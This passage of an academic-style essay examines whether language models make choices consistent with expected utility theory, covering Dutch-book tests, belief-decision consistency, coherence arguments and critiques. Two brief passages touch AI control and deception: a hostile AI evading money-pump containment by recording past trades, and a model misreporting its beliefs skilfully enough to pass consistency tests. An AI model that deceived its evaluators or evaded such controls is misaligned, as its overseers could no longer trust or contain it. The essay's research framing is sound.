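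In Helzner's simulations, adding gambles with stated probabilities, while keeping the total number of choices the same, narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%. With unlimited data, adding them would help, because the utilities are the only unknowns in such gambles.

Helzner tried the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models now, with insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns. In two of the four combinations of model and task, α changed systematically with the temperature setting. The results for the other two were inconclusive.

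The main weakness of α as a measure of coherence is that it treats every departure from the theory as noise. If an agent always chooses the sure 3000 and then the 20% chance of 4000, the best-fitting version of the formula describes it as a noisy expected utility maximiser that picks the sure 3000 about 85% of the time and the 20% chance of 4000 about 39% of the time. α alone wouldn't reveal that the agent is following a different rule without any noise.

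With an open model, a tester can read the strength of a preference directly from the scores that the model gives its possible answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses these scores to grade how well models satisfy six conditions. One of the measures presents the same investment under two labels, A and B, and calculates

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)].

A model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% gets 0.8. At half the temperature, the same model would pick A 69% of the time and get about 0.62, even though its underlying scores for A and B are the same. The measure for dominated investments, by contrast, is 1 whenever the model picks the better investment more than half the time, whether that is 51% or 99%. A score of 0.8 on one condition and 1 on another therefore doesn't mean that the first failure is worse.

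The same study estimates each model's attitude to risk with the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is an investment's expected return and σ its standard deviation. A larger β means more caution. Between an investment with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and one with 12% and 20%, an agent prefers the safer one if β is above about 1.67. Fine-tuning brought one open model's β close to several preset values. This formula is the expected utility of a quadratic utility function, so the estimate assumes the theory instead of testing it. The study also never mixed two investments with a third.

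### Betting against a model's forecasts

When nobody supplies the probabilities, the agent's own beliefs must also be consistent with each other. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts it. Bruno de Finetti proved that a list of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the size of the best Dutch book as a score.

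In one example, a model forecast a stock's return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a 40% chance that the return would be between −1 and 0, a 38.33% chance of between 0 and 1, and an 81.67% chance of between −1 and 1. The first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader can buy a third of a unit of each narrow-range bet and sell a third of a unit of the wide-range one. The payoffs cancel whatever the stock does, and the trader keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011 per unit staked. This is also the size of the correction needed, since raising both narrow-range forecasts by 0.011 and lowering the wide-range one by 0.011 makes all three consistent.

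Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date, with 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate conversation. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of about 100. Accuracy varied far less, with the average squared error of the forecasts ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models still tended to be more accurate.

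Random sampling doesn't seem to be the main cause of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only a little. Asking all 14 questions at once cut the guaranteed profit almost to zero, so the model could give consistent forecasts when it saw the related events together. Some irrelevant remarks, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, raised the profit by as much as ten times.

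The profit can rise but never fall as a tester adds events, so scores from question lists of different lengths aren't comparable. E has the same problem, because extra purchases can only lower it. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared lists of equal length, and the profit was higher when the events were more closely connected logically.

Even a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% gets a perfect score.

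### Whether stated beliefs explain decisions

A model's forecasts could be perfectly consistent with one another and still be unrelated to its choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used medical cases to test whether models act on their forecasts. A model gave the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, then saw the same evidence in a separate conversation and either made a diagnosis or deferred.

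The first test checks whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information the model used in its decision. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients but diagnoses it in 20 of them. If those 20 have the disease more often than the other 80, the model used information that its stated probability did not reflect. The test doesn't assume any particular utility function, and it allows for random errors. It applies even to agents whose attitude to risk follows prospect theory.

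All 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks failed the test. To see how much this mattered, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's true condition first from the model's stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision cut the squared error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so the stated beliefs explained most of the stronger models' decisions.

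A model can fail the test even when the risks it states match its beliefs, because the test assumes that the value of a decision depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill. For example, a model might reasonably diagnose heart disease more readily in older patients because missing it would do them more harm. If older patients also had the disease more often than younger patients with the same stated risk, the model would fail the test.

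A second test checks whether choices shift towards actions that suit a sick patient as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Llama 4 Scout's choices about children with fever violated this condition, and the other six results were compatible with no shift between some levels of stated probability.

Passing both tests means only that some nearly rational agent with those beliefs could have made the same decisions. A model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also pass. The second test, like a Dutch book or E, uses only the model's own answers, but the first also requires the patients' true conditions. Models that did well on these tests weren't reliably better at keeping their probabilities consistent with one another.

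### When nearly satisfying the axioms means being close

Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove that under certain conditions an agent that violates independence only slightly must be close to an expected utility maximiser.

They start with two lotteries, L and M, that the agent ranks equal. Independence requires that mixing both with a third lottery in the same proportion p leaves them equal. The relaxed axiom lets the tester restore equality by mixing M in a slightly different proportion, as long as it is within ε of p. Suppose an agent satisfies this axiom and its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Then some function V represents its preferences, and some expected utility function EU stays close to V:

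|V(L) − EU(L)| < n²ε for every lottery L,

where n is the number of possible prizes. Both functions run from 0 to 1 and agree on sure outcomes. With three prizes and an ε of 0.01, they differ by less than 0.09. With ten prizes the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing.

A related theorem gives a tighter limit. For each lottery, the tester finds the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that lottery and a gamble that gives the best prize with probability p and the worst prize otherwise. Under expected utility theory, the p for a mixture of lotteries is the weighted average of the p values for its parts. If the p for every mixture differs from that average by less than ε, and the agent always prefers a higher chance of the best prize, then V and EU differ by less than (n−1)ε.

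Chambers and Echenique illustrate the idea with an agent that follows prospect theory, using parameters estimated from people's choices. The agent chooses the sure 3000 in the first choice and a 20% chance of 4000 over a 25% chance of 3000 in the second. Raising the 25% chance by two percentage points is enough to make it switch in the second choice, which makes the pair consistent with expected utility.

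The adjustment for the agent's preferences as a whole has to be larger. With the same parameters, the agent is indifferent between a sure 3000 and a 93.7% chance of 4000. Independence then requires it to be indifferent between a 25% chance of 3000 and a 23.4% chance of 4000, but it treats the 25% chance of 3000 as equal to only about a 19.8% chance of 4000. To restore indifference, the mixing proportion for the 4000 gamble has to fall from 25% to about 21%, so ε must be at least 0.04. With three prizes, the first theorem then guarantees only that V and EU differ by less than about 0.35. The actual difference is smaller, at least for gambles between the best and worst prizes, where it is never more than about 0.1.

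This kind of closeness limits how much a violation of expected utility theory can matter. If V and EU never differ by more than 0.1, an agent that chose by EU instead of V would lose at most 0.2, as measured by V. The two functions can still rank two options in opposite orders if the options have similar values, so an agent can be close to expected utility theory and fail Allais's test every time.

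A tester could estimate ε for a language model by finding the points at which it switches between lotteries. The largest violation found is a lower bound on ε, because ε has to cover every mixture and a test can include only some of them.

The theorems also leave out some agents, such as the u–v agent, whose preferences violate continuity by jumping at certainty. When the probabilities are unknown and the stakes have no upper limit, Chambers and Echenique use a different theorem, but it can't show that a maxmin agent is close to expected utility. Suppose such an agent thinks the chance of state 1 is between 1/3 and 2/3. It values a bet that pays 100 only in state 1 at 33.3, and a bet that pays 100 only in state 2 at the same amount. Half of each bet pays 50 in either state, which is 16.7 more than independence allows. With prizes of 1,000, the excess is 167. Because the excess grows with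 the stakes, no fixed margin covers it.

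## Whether artificial agents should be held to expected utility theory

Researchers have two reasons to care how far a model's choices depart from expected utility theory. Some predict that capable agents will come to maximise expected utility, and so expect today's departures to disappear. This could happen even if it turned out to be bad for us. Others recommend the theory as a standard for grading agents, which could be useful even if no agent ever met it completely.

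### The argument from self-defeating choices

In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a well-known case for the prediction. He imagines a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator pays $1 million for a liver that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000 to spend. Once no such swap remains, the administrator's choices fit a single price per life, apart from complications with options too large for the budget, even though the administrator may never have thought of a price.

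Yudkowsky extends the argument to risk with a money pump like the urn trader's, in which the agent pays a penny for each swap. He infers that an agent that never wastes what it wants must act as if it multiplied utilities by probabilities. He acknowledges that his examples aren't proofs, and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But people might be unable to spot the mistakes that a much more intelligent machine still makes, so it would look coherent to them.

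In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes how artificial agents might come to maximise expected utility. Competition may gradually remove agents that others can exploit, even if nobody designs the survivors to maximise anything. Developers also train most AI agents by reinforcement learning, which sets an explicit objective. However, Levine warns that such an agent often doesn't pursue the same reward in new situations, so we can't infer from the training reward what, if anything, it will maximise afterwards.

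### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, rejects the argument's mathematical premise that an agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy if no expected utility function fits it. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Writers on AI have credited several theorems with proving this premise, but none of them proves it.

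| Theorem | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit an expected utility function | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
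| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Wald's theorem comes closest to justifying expected utility theory as a standard for artificial agents, and Yudkowsky calls it the real argument behind his examples. Money-pump arguments might supply the rest of the justification, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley thinks the money pump for completeness depends on a doubtful assumption.

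Suppose someone prefers neither a Fabergé egg to their lost wedding album nor the album to the egg. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete. Making them choose doesn't remove the gap, because they can choose arbitrarily.

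A trader could try to exploit this. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers the album in exchange. The agent has no preference either way, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg without the dollar in exchange for the album. If the agent accepts again, it has the egg back but has lost the dollar.

Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. It doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so refusing doesn't go against its preferences.

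The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out one option and left another that the agent liked even less. If strict preferences are transitive, the agent would then prefer the option it had turned down to both of these. An agent that knew which trades were coming would have foreseen this and kept what it had.

This policy makes choices depend on the past, as resolute choice does. But a resolute agent sometimes has to refuse a sure 3000 that it would otherwise take, whereas Thornley's agent never has to refuse something it prefers. Gustafsson's stronger money pump for completeness assumes that only what can still happen should affect a choice. Even if that is a rule of rationality, Thornley sees little reason to expect advanced AI systems to follow it.

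Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so those arguments are in doubt too, although the money pump against strict reversals of independence still works.

### What the critics replied

Much of the discussion under Thornley's post was about the word "theorem". Oliver Habryka objected that the theorems in the table are plainly about coherence, and that hardly anyone had claimed that every advanced AI would fit the theory exactly. Thornley answered that none of the theorems proves the argument's premise, so the argument fails whatever we call them.

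Habryka also asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Another commenter suggested three: a system that would need too many resources to work out complete preferences, one that copies humans' incomplete preferences, and one that takes a default action in situations unlike its training.

Yudkowsky replied that if an agent has no preference between two things, he could swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump. Thornley's policy prevents this because the agent would refuse the last swap. Yudkowsky then pointed out that nobody can exploit a rock either, because it wants nothing, and that an agent can also pursue a dominated strategy by passing up free money. But an agent with a preferential gap between an apple and a banana needn't pass up free money, since, as one commenter noted, it could still trade its apple for a banana and $10,000.

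A better reply is that under the policy, each choice commits the agent a little further, so after enough choices it may behave as if its preferences were complete. Thornley accepts this but says it could take a very long time or never happen. Another commenter proposed that such an agent acts as if it had picked one of several utility functions at random and stuck to it. If so, someone watching a single episode might see nothing unusual, though the agent could pursue quite different aims in the next one.

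Suppose an agent turns down $100 for a good gamble, loses, and then gets an offer of $90. The policy as first stated would make the agent refuse the $90, so Thornley now restricts the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about the outcome in the meantime.

An agent must remember past offers to follow the policy. A language model that answers each offer in a separate conversation can't do this, so a trader could still exploit it. Thornley is right about the theorems, but this leaves open whether real agents will become more coherent for practical reasons.

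### How strong the pressure is

The research group AI Impacts looked at those practical reasons. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what must hold before the risk of loss makes an agent change:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to matter.
- The agent sees the loss as a reason to become coherent.
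- The agent can alter its own preferences.

Even detecting incoherence could be hard. An agent with preferences over 500 outcomes would have to check more than 20 million triples to be sure that none formed a cycle. The loss from incoherence also depends on who the agent meets. The u–v agent with a 10% premium for certainty would lose 60 on average to the trader with the urn, but if nobody ever makes it such offers, it has little reason to change. A deployed language model usually can't change its own preferences, though its developer can. The developer presumably wants the model to share the developer's aims, and any coherence would be a by-product.

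Coherence alone does not rule out any behaviour. As the researcher Rohin Shah pointed out, whatever an agent does, even twitching on the ground, some utility function over complete histories gives it the top score. To predict what an agent will do, we also have to specify what it cares about. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades.

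AI Impacts doubts that strange utility functions of this kind would be common. An agent that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It would then waste less and pursue its original aims more forcefully, much as a company achieves more when it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. This seems plausible for agents that already have something like preferences. AI Impacts does not estimate how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and allows that it may often be too weak to matter.

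### Whether next-word predictors must be exploitable

The philosopher Simon Goldstein predicts nearly the opposite. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, he argues that a language model can't become an expected utility maximiser, because picking the most likely continuation of a text is a different task from picking the best action.

Suppose a model is unsure which ranking of three actions should come next, and spreads its probability like this.

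| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

If we ask about two actions at a time, the model assigns a 60% probability each to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it always gives its most likely answer, its choices form a cycle. If it samples its answers, it can contradict itself whenever it gives some probability to more than one ranking.

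Forecasts can fail in the same way. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model is unsure which of three views is right. It gives 40% probability to the view that A is 30% likely and B is 40% likely, 30% to the view that they are 10% and 20% likely, and 30% to the view that they are 20% and 10% likely. Its most likely answers are 30% for A and 40% for B, but only 30% for "A or B", because the last two views agree on that total. A trader can sell it $100 bets on A and B for a total of $70, buy a $100 bet on "A or B" from it for $30, and keep $40 whatever happens. A person with the same doubts could average the three views to get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which is the sum of the first two.

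Both examples work only if the model is quite uncertain. If a single ranking had more than half the probability, a model that always gave its most likely answer would follow that ranking in every pairwise choice. Goldstein expects enough uncertainty because a model that learns to predict human text has to reproduce the variety in it. He also assumes that the model's probabilities for related questions are consistent with one another. A model could avoid some contradictions by dropping that consistency, but he thinks it would then predict text less accurately.

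Goldstein's argument is weakest where it sets aside later training. In a footnote, he calls fine-tuning with human feedback irrelevant because the model still produces probabilities for words. But fine-tuning can change how widely those probabilities spread. Levine notes that developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and coding. A model trained this way can earn the full reward by putting all its probability on the right answer.

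A reasoning model can also calculate before it answers, so predicting words doesn't rule out consistent choices. The model may phrase the calculation differently each time, but if every version reaches the same average payoffs, its choices won't be circular. In the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash switched from a gamble to a sure amount at the same point in every repetition.

The evidence better supports Goldstein's weaker claim, that language models are often exploitable. Andrews and Sarkar could make a guaranteed profit against every model they tested, and reasoning reduced but did not eliminate the conflict between models' choices and prices.

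Goldstein accepts that a model can stay consistent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar's profit almost disappeared when they asked all their questions at once. This counts against Goldstein's suggestion that people might control a hostile AI by draining its resources through money pumps. People would have to stop the AI from keeping a record of earlier trades, or hope that it never used one.

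### Grading without an answer key

We can still evaluate agents by expected utility theory even if nothing forces them to conform to it. The test doesn't require us to know the correct choices or assume particular aims for the agent. It also fits how developers build these systems. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, explains that AI researchers adopted the theory because they could describe most tasks that need intelligence as maximising some expected score. If a trained model's choices fit a utility function, the developer can compare that function with the intended one.

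Because expected utility theory leaves so much open, terrible agents can also satisfy it. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. It also doesn't require beliefs to be true. Levine describes a drone that should deliver a pizza but has a map that mislabels a highway as the destination. The drone could follow the theory perfectly and still set the pizza down on the highway.

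An evaluator can deal with this by testing aims and beliefs separately. It is a bigger problem when developers train models to be coherent. If AI Impacts is right that coherent agents pursue their aims more forcefully, removing inconsistencies from a model with bad aims could make it more dangerous.

Consistency also makes behaviour easier to predict. For a coherent agent, one indifference point determines the ranking of every lottery over 0, 3000 and 4000. But other stable rules are about as easy to predict. Predicting the u–v agent's choices takes only one more number, the size of its premium. Tan and colleagues also argue that the theory alone is of little use in predicting what an AI system will do. A utility function that fits a model's choices about money may not predict its choices about a patient's health.

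In some settings we may want an agent to violate expected utility theory. Suppose one drug works for half of patients, while a new one works for somewhere between 30% and 80%. An adviser with a single best estimate of 55% recommends the new drug, while one that guards against the worst case recommends the old one. A hospital might reasonably prefer the second adviser. Its caution can violate the sure-thing principle, as Ellsberg's urn shows, and the trader Elga and Gustafsson describe could exploit this. But a hospital is more likely to have poor evidence about a new drug than to encounter such a trader.

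In Savage's theory, the agent supplies its own probabilities when nobody states the odds. Naudé notes disagreement about where those probabilities should come from, and concludes that the theory suits narrow applications in "small worlds". An evaluator can therefore score choices with stated probabilities separately from choices with unknown ones, since not knowing the odds can't explain inconsistency when the odds are stated.

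### What consistency costs

Inconsistent choices can waste money, time or lives, as the hospital example shows, but avoiding them takes work. Levine considers the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, because the number of possible futures to compare grows exponentially.

Naudé describes a way to put a price on this work. An agent starts with a habit p₀ that gives each option some probability, and thinking moves it to a new set of probabilities p. The cost of thinking is how far p is from p₀, and the agent can afford at most B:

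Σ p(L) log₂[p(L)/p₀(L)] ≤ B.

If the agent's habit is to pick between two options with a coin toss, then always picking the better one takes 1 bit. An agent limited to half a bit can pick the better option at most 89% of the time. If we asked it the same question twice, its answers would differ about 20% of the time, even though it was choosing as well as its limit allows.

If the agent can instead think as much as it likes, with each bit of information taking a fixed amount of effort, its best policy is the logistic rule for noisy choices. Tan and colleagues mention a justification of this kind, in which agents use energy to find out which option is better. Such an agent thinks harder when more is at stake, so it can reverse its choices in a common-ratio pair, like the noisy agent whose errors imitated Allais's pattern, even though it uses its effort sensibly.

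Comparing a sure 3000 with an 80% chance of 4000 takes one multiplication, so limited computing power doesn't excuse inconsistency on such choices in a reasoning model that can plan a software project. It is a better excuse when a model has to weigh thousands of loosely related outcomes, and checking them all would take more computation than avoiding the mistakes is worth. A fair test would report how much a model loses through its inconsistencies and how much computation it used, as well as how often it was inconsistent.

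### Whose preferences should be coherent

Tan and colleagues mainly criticise the idea that aligning an AI system means getting it to satisfy human preferences. This approach usually relies on rational-choice models, which treat people's choices as noisy attempts to maximise a utility function. Developers infer the function from those choices and train the system to maximise it.

Tan and colleagues object that people depart from the theory systematically as well as randomly. Under such a model, someone who takes the sure 3000 and then the 20% chance of 4000 appears to be a confused person with an ordinary utility function. The assistant might then "correct" a preference the person would defend. Learning people's biases along with their preferences doesn't fully solve this, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of the two, including, in principle, one in which the person is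 trying to get what they want least.

People may also have values that they can't trade off at any fixed rate. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models such people much as Levi did, with several competing utility functions, except that their final pick is often partly random. Forcing a model to choose hides whether it can rank the options, so a tester can let it answer that it can't, and then use Thornley's check of improving one option slightly to see whether the answer changes.

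An assistant that serves many people and follows the majority can also end up with cyclic preferences, even if every user is coherent. Suppose the percentages in Goldstein's table are shares of an assistant's users. Then 60% of them prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The assistant could add up the users' utilities instead, but utilities have no common unit across people, so somebody has to decide how to weigh them.

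The assistant could also rank one option above another only when the first is better for some users and worse for none. Its preferences would then be incomplete, but with Thornley's policy it could still avoid ending up with an option that everyone likes less than what they had. A complete ranking would require it to favor some users over others when they disagree.

Tan and colleagues would replace the single ranking with standards that suit the system's role and that the people affected can agree on. They also suggest building tools with "locally coherent" preferences, which are consistent within a task but don't fit one utility function across all tasks. A booking assistant, for example, could apply one trade-off between price and travel time throughout a trip without ranking travel against medicine. This keeps much of the benefit of testing for coherence, though someone still has to decide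 where one task ends and the next begins.

### An adviser that likes guarantees

Suppose a language model advises people on savings. It recommends a bond that pays a guaranteed £3,000 over a fund with an 80% chance of paying £4,000 and otherwise nothing. It is then told that the client has to apply for one or the other, and that only a quarter of applicants for each will be accepted, and it recommends applying for the fund instead. This is the common-ratio reversal, and an evaluator has to decide what to do about it.

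The evaluator should first check that the reversal is stable by repeating both questions for the same client with the options in both orders. It also helps to describe the application explicitly, because an adviser shown only a 25% chance of £3,000 and a 20% chance of £4,000 might distrust both figures equally, even though it trusted the guarantee. When the question mentions the application, any doubt about the fund's 80% chance counts against the fund in both cases.

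The guarantee might also be useful in itself, because a client who knows that £3,000 is coming can sign a lease today. Yudkowsky accepts this as a good reason to value certainty, but says that value should rise smoothly as the money becomes more certain. The evaluator can test whether planning explains the adviser's preference for the bond by cutting the chances slightly, to 99% for the bond and 79.2% for the fund. If the adviser then abandons the bond, planning probably doesn't explain it.

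If no such reason turns up and the client's own preferences fit expected utility theory, then at least one of the recommendations is wrong for them. If the client cares only about average winnings, choosing the bond is a mistake that costs £200 on average. If the client values £4,000 at only 1.2 times as much as £3,000, applying for the fund is a mistake about as bad as losing one percentage point from a chance of £3,000.

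The adviser can find out which mistake it is making by asking the client whether the extra £1,000 would improve their life at least a quarter as much as the first £3,000, a question Yudkowsky recommends people ask themselves. If so, the fund is at least as good as the bond in both cases; if not, the bond is better in both. The evaluator can then add the client's answer to the prompt and rerun the test. An adviser that still reverses its recommendation is failing to apply what the client told it, which is a fault whether or not one accepts the independence axiom.

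Some clients will say they value the guarantee for its own sake, even after they see the conflict. Yudkowsky replies that a brief feeling of certainty shouldn't outweigh what the money could do. That is persuasive when the uncertainty lasts a minute, as in his example, but less so when a client would worry about the fund for a year. If the client still wants to apply for the fund, the adviser should warn them that they may want to switch to the bond once accepted. They can then decide beforehand whether to keep the fund, and avoid paying a fee to switch.
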